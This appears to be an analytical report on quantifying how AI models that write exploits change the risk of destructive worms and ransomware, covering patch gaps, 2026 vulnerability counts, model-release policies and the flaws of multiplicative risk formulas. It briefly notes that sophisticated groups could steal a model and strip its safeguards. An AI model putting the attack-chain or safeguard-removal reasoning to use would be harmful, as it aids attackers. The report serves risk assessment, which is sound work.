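| Half of users within 100 days | 85 days | 144 days |
| 90% of users within three months | 16 days | 39 days |
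| 90% of users within two weeks | 1 day | 6 days |

The first row uses installation data from 2008 to 2014. The other two cover the range that Halstead and Righetti find plausible for widely used software today, though they have little recent data. The best example is from 2021, when more than 92% of vulnerable Microsoft Exchange servers had the fix within 23 days. Owners had an unusually strong reason to patch quickly because attackers were already exploiting the flaws.

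If installation is now this fast, instant exploits would leave computers exposed for two to four times as long as they would otherwise be today, though still for less time than slow exploits did a decade ago. Even if 90% of 400 million computers with a flaw get the fix, 40 million remain vulnerable, which is four times the number an elite exploit requires.

According to the security company Rapid7, 71% of vulnerability exploitation already starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). Lohn and Jackson explain that installing fixes is hard to speed up because owners can't regularly take some systems offline, and many organisations won't install an update until they know it won't break anything. In their model, making installation five times as fast does more good than writing every fix instantly.

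### Why risk could rise first and fall later

The patch gap, the time between the release of a fix and its installation, is the main reason to expect a short-term rise in risk. AI speeds up finding flaws, writing exploits and writing fixes, but it does less to speed up installation. Halstead and Righetti therefore think that releasing a model with better hacking skills would raise the risk from worms for between two weeks and three months, unless governments or companies acted to speed up installation.

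Defenders can use AI to check new software before they release it, but this advantage takes longer to appear. Apple and Google release new versions of their main operating systems about once a year, so Halstead and Righetti expect the benefits to begin 6 to 12 months after the AI tools arrive. A major attack could also frighten people into improving their security.

The annual estimate depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. If the attack rate behind the 20.5% yearly chance lasted only three months and then returned to the baseline, the chance of an attack that year would be about 9%. But each flaw has its own patch gap. If AI keeps finding serious flaws in existing software, new gaps will open before the old ones close, and the "short term" could last for years.

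In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, 2026), flaws wait in a queue for a limited number of people to fix them, and each flaw attracts more attackers while it waits. The model shows that speeding up attack and defence by the same proportion can move the bottleneck in defence and push the expected number of attacks from a finite level to one that grows without limit. The result is purely theoretical, but it is a good reason not to assume that AI's effects cancel out when attackers and defenders have equal access to it.

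### What the 2026 figures show

The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search for vulnerabilities. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%.

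If the share of flaws that were exploited held steady at 1.4% while the total rose from 48,150 to 100,222, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from about 670 to about 1,400. If defenders had found all the extra flaws and attackers had ignored them, the share would have fallen by about half.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that it has confirmed attackers are using, and the list has grown more slowly than the number of recorded flaws. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions by 27 November, up 45% year on year. Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026), an earlier comparison, puts the rise at 37%, while recorded flaws rose by 105%. Those figures imply that the share of recorded flaws confirmed as exploited fell by about a third.

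CISA's list is incomplete, though. In November, VulnCheck set up decoy servers running OpenEMR, free software for medical records. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began using five new flaws within 24 hours of their publication, and that the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days. None of the five flaws was on CISA's list.

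The total number of recorded flaws is also a poor denominator, because it has grown partly as a result of more organisations being allowed to register flaws. The tracking site Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by recorded flaws for this reason. The number of exploited flaws is therefore more informative than the share. It rose in all of these sources, by somewhere between a third and 100%. But the count treats a flaw that attackers used against ten servers the same as one that could spread a worm worldwide, so it is a weak guide to the size of the losses.

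Microsoft's fixes have also surged. Hinton reports that the company averaged about 100 a month before June, then issued 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers had already used three of the flaws fixed in September and one of those fixed in October. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, warns that such totals are misleading because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others.

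The fixes help people who install them, but each one also gives attackers a clue they can use against people who don't. Windows users usually receive a month's fixes together, so installing 1,415 needn't take longer than installing 100. Researchers at Cisco Talos, the source of Hinton's figures, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. In Lohn and Jackson's terms, they expect α to be above 1, although it was well below 1 for the human searchers in the older data.

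### The backlog from Project Glasswing

Some software makers can't fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos models so they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers, and keeps a public record of the results.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings by 2 November and marked only 217 as fixed. In two months it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

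The 217 fixes are better compared with the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had passed on to the projects concerned than with all 37,966, most of which were candidates that nobody had yet checked. That puts the share fixed at about 4%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94% of them. By the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed 629 fixes (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*), or about 12%. Some of the increase may be earlier fixes that were recorded late.

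The record also leaves out much of the benefit. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without reporting them in that record. Large companies have more staff for this work than volunteer projects do, so the public backlog probably makes the project look less effective than it is. The backlog is still good evidence that finding flaws is no longer the slowest step for open-source software.

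An unfixed flaw is less dangerous while it stays secret. People who find one normally tell the software maker privately and publish the details after a deadline. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this deadline from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The shorter deadline puts pressure on slow makers and makes sense if attackers with AI would soon find the same flaws anyway. But in 2021 software makers took an average of 52 days to fix the critical flaws that Google's Project Zero reported. Unless AI has made them much faster, some will miss a 30-day deadline, and attackers could then learn of flaws that have no fix.

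### Three ways to release a model

Halstead and Righetti asked their survey respondents how the risk of a worm causing more than $10 billion in damage would differ under three policies companies could use to release a model that meets the Elite Exploit Uplift condition.

| Policy | Who can use the model | Attackers most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights without safeguards | Anyone, with no restrictions | None |
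| Restricted access | Customers of the developer's own service, where the model refuses hacking requests | Hobbyists and individual professionals (TA1 and TA2) |
| Four-month head start | Vetted defenders without restrictions and the public with safeguards, then anyone | TA1 and TA2 for four months; later all classes, if defenders have fixed enough flaws |

The median expert and median superforecaster thought restricted access and the head start would each reduce risk compared with open release. Answers varied widely, and some respondents expected little effect.

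Part of the disagreement was about who can get past safeguards. The survey described safeguards that five specialists couldn't reliably defeat in a week but ten could in two months. A TA3 group is roughly defined as ten professionals working for several months, so this policy was unlikely to stop a well-organised criminal gang. The policy also assumed security good enough to keep most individual hackers, but not states, from stealing the model. Many respondents worried that a sophisticated group would steal the model, remove the safeguards and sell exploits to others. Less skilled attackers would then regain the ability that the policy was meant to deny them.

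Safeguards that stop only some people also reduce the risk less than proportionally, because a worm needs only one willing attacker. The paper's 85% willingness for TA2 corresponds to an average of about 1.9 willing hackers. If safeguards stopped half of TA2 at random, the chance that at least one willing hacker remained would be 61%. In the illustration where AI raises both of TA2's skills, the yearly chance of an attack from any class would fall from 20.5% to about 16%. Stopping nine in ten would lower it to about 7.5%. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because the people most determined to attack would try hardest to get around the safeguards.

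The head start gives Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted bug hunters the model four months before its open release. Respondents doubted that this would be enough time, because defenders have so much software to check and must decide which flaws to fix first. Users also need time to install the fixes. If 90% of users take three months to install a fix, defenders have only about one month to find the flaw and write the fix. Some respondents also thought that the open release would cancel much of the benefit. This is more likely if AI keeps finding new flaws than if four months of searching removes most of them.

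The survey's version of restricted access is also stricter than anything a single company could achieve. It assumed that no open-weight model would be meaningfully better than the best of mid-2024. Rescorla (2026) writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that by July 2026, some open Chinese models rivalled the leading closed ones on some tasks. Rescorla thinks safeguards are modestly effective but can't stop sophisticated users, who can switch to open models.

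A company that restricts its own model therefore mostly gains time. Halstead and Righetti estimate that open models lag by about six months, and suggest that developers setting capability thresholds should count only the harm expected in the first 6 to 12 months. That is reasonable for measuring one company's contribution, but if every company did this, nobody would count the damage that continued after the first year.

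Anthropic's approach so far resembles the head start, but without a promise of open release. In October 2026, the company merged Glasswing with another programme for security professionals and created three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). Wider access lets more defenders search for flaws, but it also adds to the number waiting to be fixed.

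### How much risk is too much?

The public thresholds mentioned earlier also count deaths and injuries. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, covers single incidents that cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, or that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its threshold at $100 billion in damage, or thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

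These thresholds should be compared with the range of damages from one worm, not the expected yearly loss. If $10 billion to $150 billion is the central 90% of a lognormal distribution, almost every worm would cost more than $1 billion and about one in eight would cost more than $100 billion. The yearly chance of a worm causing damage above OpenAI's threshold would then be about 0.5% at baseline, and about 2.6% if AI raised both of TA2's skills.

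Most of the financial harm from a worm is lost work and sales, which may not count as property damage under SB 53. The law's cyberattack clause also concerns AI acting without meaningful human oversight, so it may not cover a hacker who uses AI to write an exploit and then releases the worm personally.

Neither threshold specifies how likely the harm must be before a company has to hold a model back. A risk estimate can't supply that number, because it also depends on what the model is worth to its users, what safeguards would cost and how much the same model helps defenders. Even the value of preventing attacks is open to dispute, since intelligence agencies use exploits against terrorists and hostile states. The company that releases a model earns the revenue, but other people would often bear most of the losses from a worm, so the company has a reason to accept more risk than they would.

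## Do more detailed models give better estimates?

GovAI's worm model falls between simpler and more detailed ways of estimating the risk from AI-assisted attacks. A simpler method is to have experts estimate the whole risk as one number. A more detailed one is to split each attack into steps and estimate how likely the attacker is to complete each of them. Nobody has checked any of these methods against later attacks, so the choice between them depends on how each produces its estimates and on forecasting research from other fields.

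### Nine attacks and four factors

The research group SaferAI took the detailed approach in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Its team built nine models, one for each type of attack. All nine use the same formula:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The table uses RAND's levels of operational capacity, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top operations of the strongest states).

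| Level | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Redirecting payments after a phishing email | Small and medium firms, regional banks |
| OC2 | Stealing data and threatening to publish it | Clinics, law firms, schools |
| OC2 | Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | Small and medium firms |
| OC3 | Flooding an online service with traffic | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Small and medium firms |
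| OC3 | Ransomware | Large firms |
| OC4 | Cutting off electricity | A company with about 500,000 customers |
| OC4 | Cutting off electricity | A company with 7–9 million customers |
| OC5 | Espionage | A large aerospace and weapons company |

None of the nine attacks is a worm, so SaferAI's results can't be used to check GovAI's. The models also differ in that SaferAI's formula counts every attack in a year, while GovAI's worm model stops at the first. If AI let each gang attack twice as often, the expected damage in SaferAI's formula would double, but the worm model's result would barely change.

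SaferAI's models lack one detail that GovAI's have, a separate factor for willingness. Instead, the number of attackers and the number of attempts each depend on both what people can do and what they choose to do. This became a problem when SaferAI asked experts how many more attacks a ransomware gang would make with better AI. Some thought that automating the technical work would allow many more, while others doubted that gangs would want the extra attention from the police. The first group was talking about capability and the second about willingness, but both had to express their views as estimates of the same quantity.

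### One ransomware model in numbers

SaferAI published its working for the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium firms. The attacker is an "affiliate", a gang of about ten people that gets its ransomware from a larger criminal group and shares the ransoms with it. The gang breaks into firms with 75 to 250 employees, steals their data, encrypts their files and demands about $100,000.

To estimate the number of gangs, the team started with a guess of 700 affiliates worldwide and narrowed it down:

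1. About 200 of the 700 are gangs of around ten people.
2. About 40% of those go after firms of this size, which leaves 80.
3. About 40% of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, which leaves 32.
4. About 29% of the 32 get in by exploiting a flaw in software exposed to the internet, which leaves roughly 10.

The team gives a plausible range of 1 to 40 gangs.

It estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways. The gang would have enough working time for about 150, while the record of past successes suggested 350. A gang that wanted one ransom a month would need 400, if 10% of attempts succeed and 30% of those victims pay. The team chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

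The attack's chance of success is found by multiplying the chances of success at each step. The gang has a 60% chance of getting into the network, then a 50% chance of running its software there, a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights, a 65% chance of reaching other machines and an 80% chance of encrypting them. The product is about 11%, and a few further steps that rarely fail bring it down to roughly 10%.

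Ten gangs making 200 attempts each a year would make 2,000 in total. About 200 would succeed, and about 60 victims would pay a total of around $6 million in ransoms. The model also includes what victims spend on recovery.

Publishing the working lets other people find weak points, such as the estimate that 40% of gangs both steal and encrypt data. In several of the team's sources, 83% to 96% of ransomware cases involve data theft, though some of those cases may not involve encryption. The team used 40% because it came from the source most directly relevant to their question. A share of 90% would give about 21 gangs instead of 10 and double the expected damage.

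The figure of 350 attempts also seems to contain a mistake. Much of the evidence gives three to six successful attacks a year per affiliate, but the team treats this as three or four per person and multiplies by ten. Elsewhere it assumes that the 700 affiliates have about 3,000 members in total, which would give a gang of ten 7 to 14 successes a year and imply 70 to 140 attempts. (Two convicted affiliates managed at least four to six successes a year each, but they may not be typical.) The corrected figure is close to the 150 that the gang's working time would allow, so the team's choice of 200 looks somewhat high. Readers can find this mistake because the team set out its calculation, which they could not have done if an expert had only guessed 200.

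### From benchmark scores to changes in risk

These numbers are for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. To estimate the effect of AI, SaferAI used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench tests whether a model can find, exploit or fix real flaws in software. The team ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty, then asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

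This approach lets analysts reuse the answers. When a new model gets a higher score, they can look up the corresponding estimates without running another survey.

But converting a score into a level is imprecise. The best BountyBench result the team knew of came from an OpenAI model that found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st of 47 from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and adding the 15th would take the sum past 113, so the team treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder tasks. The experts were therefore judging a hypothetical model with different strengths from the real one.

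The team combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. Arrows run from the benchmark scores to the factors and from each step of the attack to the next. The chance of completing the whole attack is:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, which matters because a gang that has already broken in is probably more skilled than average or facing a weaker target. Where an attacker could use either of two routes, the network combines their probabilities in the same way the worm model combines classes of attacker. Two independent routes with a 30% chance each would give a 51% chance that at least one works.

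The network treats each step as either a success or a failure. SaferAI acknowledges that this leaves out cases in between, such as a gang getting in but leaving traces that make the rest of the attack harder.

### Real and simulated experts

Detailed models need many estimates. For the ransomware model alone, each expert had to make 50 best guesses, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and give a range and a reason for each. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They answered separately, discussed their reasons at an online workshop and then answered again. This is a version of the Delphi method, which lets people learn from one another before settling on an estimate.

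Repeating this for all nine models would have taken too much expert time, so the team used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight. The team told it to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

Both the real and the simulated experts answered the questions about ransomware attacks on smaller firms. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of the losses, were often lower, by as much as 70%. Such gaps grow when the model multiplies the factors, so if three factors were each 70% lower, their product would be 97% lower. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts' did, in some cases more than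 ten times as large.

The human experts' estimates also had problems. One expert's estimate assuming attackers had AI was a third of the baseline value, apparently because the expert hadn't noticed the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. With only nine experts, such answers can noticeably affect the result.

### Which factors rose most

According to SaferAI's models, the AI available in October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in payment fraud by amateurs, because AI can research victims and write personalised emails. The estimates rose further for an AI able to solve both benchmarks completely.

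No single factor drove the increase across the nine models. The number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor, partly because more attacks raise the risk of arrest. In the ransomware models, the number of gangs attacking smaller firms rose, while the number attacking large firms hardly changed. The attack steps with the largest gains were generally getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, but this varied a lot between models.

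In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by the strongest states, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts predicted that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. That may have been true of some tools in 2025, but part of the fall came from the method. SaferAI's baselines often had wide, lopsided ranges, and the simulated experts tended to replace them with narrower ones.

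This can lower the estimate even when the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as the number of gangs, the team used a distribution with this average:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the most likely number of gangs is 10 and the limits are 1 and 40, the average is 13.5. If an expert keeps the most likely number at 10 but narrows the limits to 5 and 15, the average falls to 10. If the averages for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage all fell by this proportion, the estimated risk would drop by about 60%, even though the most likely values had not changed.

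SaferAI warns against using its numbers directly for decisions. They also predate Claude Mythos Preview, so they are of little use for assessing the models of late 2026. The more useful result may be that AI can increase risk through different factors in different attacks, so a test designed around one bottleneck could miss much of the increase.

### Asking for the whole risk at once

Halstead and Righetti also used the simplest method, asking respondents in the first wave of their survey directly for the probability that at least one data-damaging worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. Assuming Elite Exploit Uplift, the median expert said 41% and the median superforecaster 15%. These estimates were about 3.5 and 3 times those without it, which implies baselines of roughly 12% and 5%.

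The same survey lets us compare direct answers with answers built from parts. Multiplying the second-wave medians for capability and willingness gave a 38% yearly chance of a worm attack for experts and 26% for superforecasters. If the damage follows a lognormal distribution with a central 90% range of $1 billion to $150 billion, about 55% of those worms would cost at least $10 billion.

| Baseline chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion | Experts | Superforecasters |
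|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | About 12% | About 5% |
| Built from capability and willingness | About 21% | About 14% |

The estimated risk is two to three times as high when it is calculated from its components as when experts estimate it directly. The detailed questions may have made people think of attackers they had overlooked, or people may have slightly overestimated the risk from several classes of attacker, and the errors added up. NotPetya was the only attack to cause about $10 billion in damage between 2009 and 2025, a rate of roughly 6% a year. This is closer to the direct estimates, but one event is too little evidence to show which method is more accurate. The comparison is also imperfect because the two sets of answers were months apart and only four experts took part in the second wave.

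### Why the expected totals are so high

The survey also asked about the total damage from all data-damaging worms in 2026, and the direct answers were far above the historical record. The median expert expected $15 billion, rising to $67 billion with Elite Exploit Uplift. The median superforecaster expected $10 billion, rising to $33 billion. Major worms cost an average of about $650 million a year from 2009 to 2025, so even the baseline answers are 15 to 23 times that average.

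The survey team calculated these totals from the probabilities that respondents gave for several ranges of damage. The team multiplied each probability by the damage in that range and added up the results. Respondents could then change a total that looked wrong.

The top range, from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, strongly affects the expected damage. The median superforecaster gave it a 0.1% chance, which adds between $1 billion and $10 billion. At the midpoint of $5.5 trillion, it would add $5.5 billion, more than half of the $10 billion total. By comparison, a 35% chance of damage between $100 million and $1 billion adds at most $350 million.

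Few people can tell by intuition whether the chance of something is 0.1% or 0.01%, yet using the lower figure would reduce the total by about $5 billion. Asking for one number about the whole risk avoids multiplying many uncertain inputs, but here the answer still depended on one input that respondents had almost no way to judge.

Halstead and Righetti find the baseline totals implausible and give more weight to their other methods. They argue that small worms missing from the record can't explain the gap, because the largest attacks should account for most of the expected damage. This is a good argument, but it doesn't rule out a very rare, very large attack, which a 17-year record would probably miss.

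A better reason for doubt is that such a worm may not be possible. Halstead and Righetti use $150 billion as a rough upper limit on the loss from a worm today, and $1 trillion is nearly seven times that. Their WannaCry calculation exceeded $1 trillion only on assumptions that they doubt. If $150 billion is close to the limit, the top range should have a probability near zero, and much of the gap would disappear.

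The choice of method matters for policy. The direct answers imply that Elite Exploit Uplift would add about $52 billion a year according to the median expert, or $23 billion according to the median superforecaster. The worm model gives an increase of $1 billion to $10 billion. The estimates differ partly because the direct question covered every worm in the year, while the model covers only the first.

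The relative increases are much closer together. The direct answers suggest that the uplift would multiply both the chance of a $10 billion worm and the total damage by between three and five. This is some evidence that respondents have a more consistent view of how much AI would change the risk than of how large the risk is. But they may have raised their baseline answers by an amount that felt reasonable, which would produce similar ratios even if they knew little about AI's effect.

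### When splitting an estimate helps

A model with separate factors shows why people disagree. The median expert's estimate of the total chance of an attack differed from the worm report's by a factor of nine, and most of that gap came from different estimates of states' willingness to attack. A direct answer of 41% couldn't have shown that, or helped an AI company decide whether to test for exploit writing or worm writing.

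Murray and colleagues add that precise estimates are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damages and damages stay flat, its makers know they have to revise something. Someone who predicted only a "significant" increase could more easily explain the result away.

On the other side, Halstead and Righetti warn that extra inputs are more likely to be correlated, which amplifies errors. Suppose an analyst is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 about each input:

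| Number of inputs | Typical error if the mistakes are independent | Error if all the mistakes go the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3.4 |
| 10 | Factor of 3.6 | Factor of 58 |

Splitting an estimate into ten parts helps when the mistakes in the parts are independent, because many of them cancel out. It makes the estimate far worse when the mistakes all go the same way, for example because the analyst overrates criminals' skill at every step. SaferAI allowed for this to some extent by taking all the inputs from one expert at a time in its simulations, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces a very high total that shows up in the final range. But this can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

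Adding factors to a model gives the analyst more choices that readers will struggle to check. And a model can include only the routes to harm that its makers thought of. Halstead and Righetti's model leaves out worms that spread without an elite exploit, whereas a survey respondent who worried about them could account for them when estimating the risk directly. Direct questions are also quick to answer, so a survey can reach more people, and the median of a group is usually more accurate than any one member's estimate.

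Research on forecasting gives some support to both sides. Halstead and Righetti cite a 2024 study by Gomilsek and colleagues and Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting* as evidence that splitting a question into parts sometimes improves accuracy. They also cite a larger group of studies, including Green and Armstrong (2015) and Makridakis and Hibon (2000), to argue that simple models generally do as well as complex ones or better, especially when data is sparse. These findings are compatible, since splitting a question into a few well-chosen parts may help even if splitting it into dozens does harm. But forecasters can learn which methods work more easily when they regularly find out whether they were right, and major worms are too rare for that.

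A model can be simple without being reduced to one question. Murray and colleagues describe a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) with only three factors: the chance that an AI has a dangerous capability, the chance that someone misuses it if so, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Instead of exact probabilities, it uses broad bands that together span several orders of magnitude. Analysts therefore don't have to choose between 2% and 5% when they can't tell which is right, but a company comparing two safeguards might find that both leave the risk in the same band.

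SaferAI also limited the detail in its modelling. Its team considered mapping every path an attacker could take through a typical company's network, but concluded that no single network was typical enough, that data at that level was too sparse, and that experts might have to answer an impossible number of questions.

The ransomware model suggests how to decide when to stop adding detail. Criminals and the police publish some information about successful attacks, but hardly anyone counts the failures. An analyst can therefore roughly estimate the number of successes from published records, but would have to guess the number of attempts and the success rate. Splitting successes into these two factors adds work and probably error to the baseline estimate. The split is worthwhile when the analyst wants to know what AI will change, because an AI that helps a gang attack more firms calls for different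 tests and defences from one that helps it get past better security.

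## Where does multiplying the three factors go wrong?

For a single attacker, multiplying gives the right expected loss as long as each factor takes the earlier ones as given:

expected damage = P(capable) × P(attacks | capable) × average damage if that attacker attacks

This follows from the rules of probability and needs no assumption about how attackers behave. The worm model departs from it by multiplying the factors for whole classes of attackers and using one damage figure for all of them. Some of the resulting errors are too small to matter, but one could make the estimate about fifty times too low.

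### Counting the attackers

Halstead and Righetti assume that either everyone in a class of attackers is capable or nobody is, in which case multiplying the three factors is exact for the whole class. In Elite Exploit Uplift, however, only a quarter of individual professional hackers (TA2) gain the ability to write elite exploits. If several hackers are willing to attack, only one of them needs to be in that quarter for an attack to be possible. Survey respondents estimated the probability that "a randomly selected actor" could do the work, and they could have taken this to mean either the chance that the whole class is capable or the share of its members who are.

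To see how much this matters, suppose that a class has N members and that each independently has a small chance q of being willing. The chance that nobody is willing is (1 − q)^N, which is close to e^(−Nq). Willingness, w, is one minus this chance, so the average number of willing actors is about:

λ = −ln(1 − w)

A willingness of 85% therefore implies about 1.9 willing hackers. If a share c of the class is capable, and willing hackers are as skilled as the rest, the average number who are both willing and capable is cλ. The chance that there is at least one is:

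P(attack) = 1 − e^(−cλ) = 1 − (1 − w)^c

With w = 85% and c = 25%, this gives 38%, while the product gives 21%.

The independent formula never gives a lower result than the product. The two nearly agree when willingness is low, because a class then almost never contains two willing actors. Multiplying mostly distorts the estimates for lone hackers. For the strongest states (TA5), with a willingness of 3%, the two results differ by less than 2%.

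For classes with many willing members, the larger difficulty is that willingness can't exceed 100%. A class with five willing members on average has a willingness of 99.3%, and a class with 1,000 has one of practically 100%, so the product hardly distinguishes between them. Suppose 1,000 hackers are willing and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being capable. The product gives a 0.1% chance of an attack, but on average one of the hackers is capable, and the chance that at least one is capable is 63%.

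The next table applies this to TA2 after AI has raised its exploit capability to 25%, while its capability for the remaining steps is still 8%. The third column assumes that exploit skill varies from hacker to hacker, but that either everyone in TA2 can finish the worm or nobody can.

| Average number of willing hackers | Product | Only exploit skill varies | Both skills vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.7% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
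| 10 | 2% | 7.3% | 18% |
| 100 | 2% | 8% | 86% |

Nobody has directly estimated the number of willing hackers. Between 1998 and 2005, lone hackers released roughly one worm a year with an apparently destructive motive. If one in ten people who wanted to release such a worm could write it, about ten people a year were willing. Few of those worms damaged data, so fewer people may have been willing to release one that did.

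The 85% may not imply 1.9 willing hackers either. An analyst might think there is an 85% chance that TA2 contains a hundred people who would attack and a 15% chance that it contains none. With a quarter of the class capable, the chance of an attack would be close to 85%, so 38% isn't an upper limit.

The best argument for multiplying the factors is that much of the doubt about capability applies to all the hackers at once. TA2 hackers would use the same AI models against the same software. If the models can't write a reliable worm, or the software has no suitable flaw left, all the hackers fail. The 8% for the remaining steps probably reflects this kind of doubt more than differences between hackers, which makes the third column more plausible than the fourth. By contrast, a trial that counts how many hackers succeed measures the share of the class that succeeds.

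SaferAI's formula largely avoids the problem because it has a separate term for the number of attackers. Halstead and Righetti now think including such a term might have been better, but it wouldn't be enough to fix the worm model. The analyst would also have to specify how many of those actors are willing to attack and how much of the uncertainty about their skill is common to all of them.

### When one factor changes another

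Suppose that in a peaceful year there is a 1% chance of a worm, which would cost $10 billion. In a year of serious conflict between major powers there is a 9% chance, and the worm would cost $90 billion because the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible. If the two kinds of year are equally likely, the average chance is 5% and the average cost is $50 billion, so the product is $2.5 billion a year. The true expected loss is $4.1 billion, because the expensive worms come in the years when worms are most likely. In general:

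average of (probability × damage) = average probability × average damage + covariance

The covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is $1.6 billion.

An error of this size can change priorities. A second threat with a constant 6% chance of costing $50 billion has an expected loss of $3 billion. The product ranks it above the first threat, although the first is worse. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, make this objection to threat × vulnerability × consequence, the formula the US Department of Homeland Security used for terrorism. They point out that the formula omits correlations between its terms, and that this omission can reverse its rankings. They take the argument from Cox (2008), *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*.

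An analyst can avoid the error by estimating the factors separately for peace and war, or for each class of attacker. The worm model already estimates capability and willingness by class, but not damage. WannaCry, which contained many errors, cost about a tenth as much as NotPetya. If a TA2 hacker's worm would cost $1 billion instead of $10 billion, the added loss from raising TA2's exploit capability to 25% would fall from $160 million a year to $16 million. But an elite exploit works on at least 10 million systems whoever holds it, and ILOVEYOU, a lone hacker's worm, reached about 50 million. So there is no strong reason to assume that lone hackers' worms would always be small.

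#### Cheaper attacks and greater willingness

If AI made elite exploits plentiful, states might use them in worms more readily, as Russia may have done after the 2017 leak. If this raised the willingness of the strongest states from 3% to 6%, the yearly chance of an attack would rise by 2.8 percentage points. At $10 billion per worm, that adds about $280 million a year, more than the $160 million from TA2's new exploit skills. The marginal-risk formula holds willingness constant, but an analyst could easily use a different figure for each case.

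Skill and willingness may also be linked within a class. People who can write elite exploits today can earn a good living legally, which may be one reason they rarely release worms. AI could give the same skill to people without such a career to lose. An estimate of willingness based on today's experts would then be too low for future attackers with the same skill.

Willing attackers can also be less capable than average. If 100 hackers are willing and a quarter of TA2 is capable, multiplying the factors as if they were independent gives 25 capable attackers. If the willing hackers are mostly the less skilled ones, and only 5% of them succeed with AI, there are five.

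#### Damage that deters or attracts

Some attackers care how much damage they do. Suppose a criminal gang has a 4% chance of releasing a worm that it expects to cost the world $10 billion, but only a 1% chance of releasing one that it expects to cost $100 billion, because the police would pursue the gang harder. The expected loss from the second worm is $1 billion, but an analyst who used the 4% figure for both worms would get $4 billion.

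For a terrorist group that wants publicity, a more destructive worm may be more attractive, so the same shortcut would give too low an answer. Because criminal gangs and terrorists are in the same class in the worm model, the two errors could partly cancel out, but nobody knows whether they do.

#### Events that affect several classes

The assumption that the five classes are independent matters little to the baseline 4.2% chance of an attack. The chance would fall to 2.9% if the other classes attacked only in years when the strongest states did, and rise to 4.3% if no two classes ever attacked in the same year.

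### Attackers who choose

Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can respond to stronger defences by choosing another target. Risk analysts have argued for years about whether a formula with fixed probabilities can account for this.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the use of probabilities in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, and that basing a probability on current knowledge is no different in principle for terrorism than for natural hazards. Brown and Cox (2011) replied with small invented cases in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*.

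In one example, the defender ranks five possible attacks by how likely they are. The attacker knows the ranking and avoids the top two because it expects strong defences, and the bottom two because it expects them to fail. The attacker therefore chooses the third, and the two attacks the defender thought most likely have no chance of happening. If the attacker instead always tries whatever the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, any ranking comes true, even a random one.

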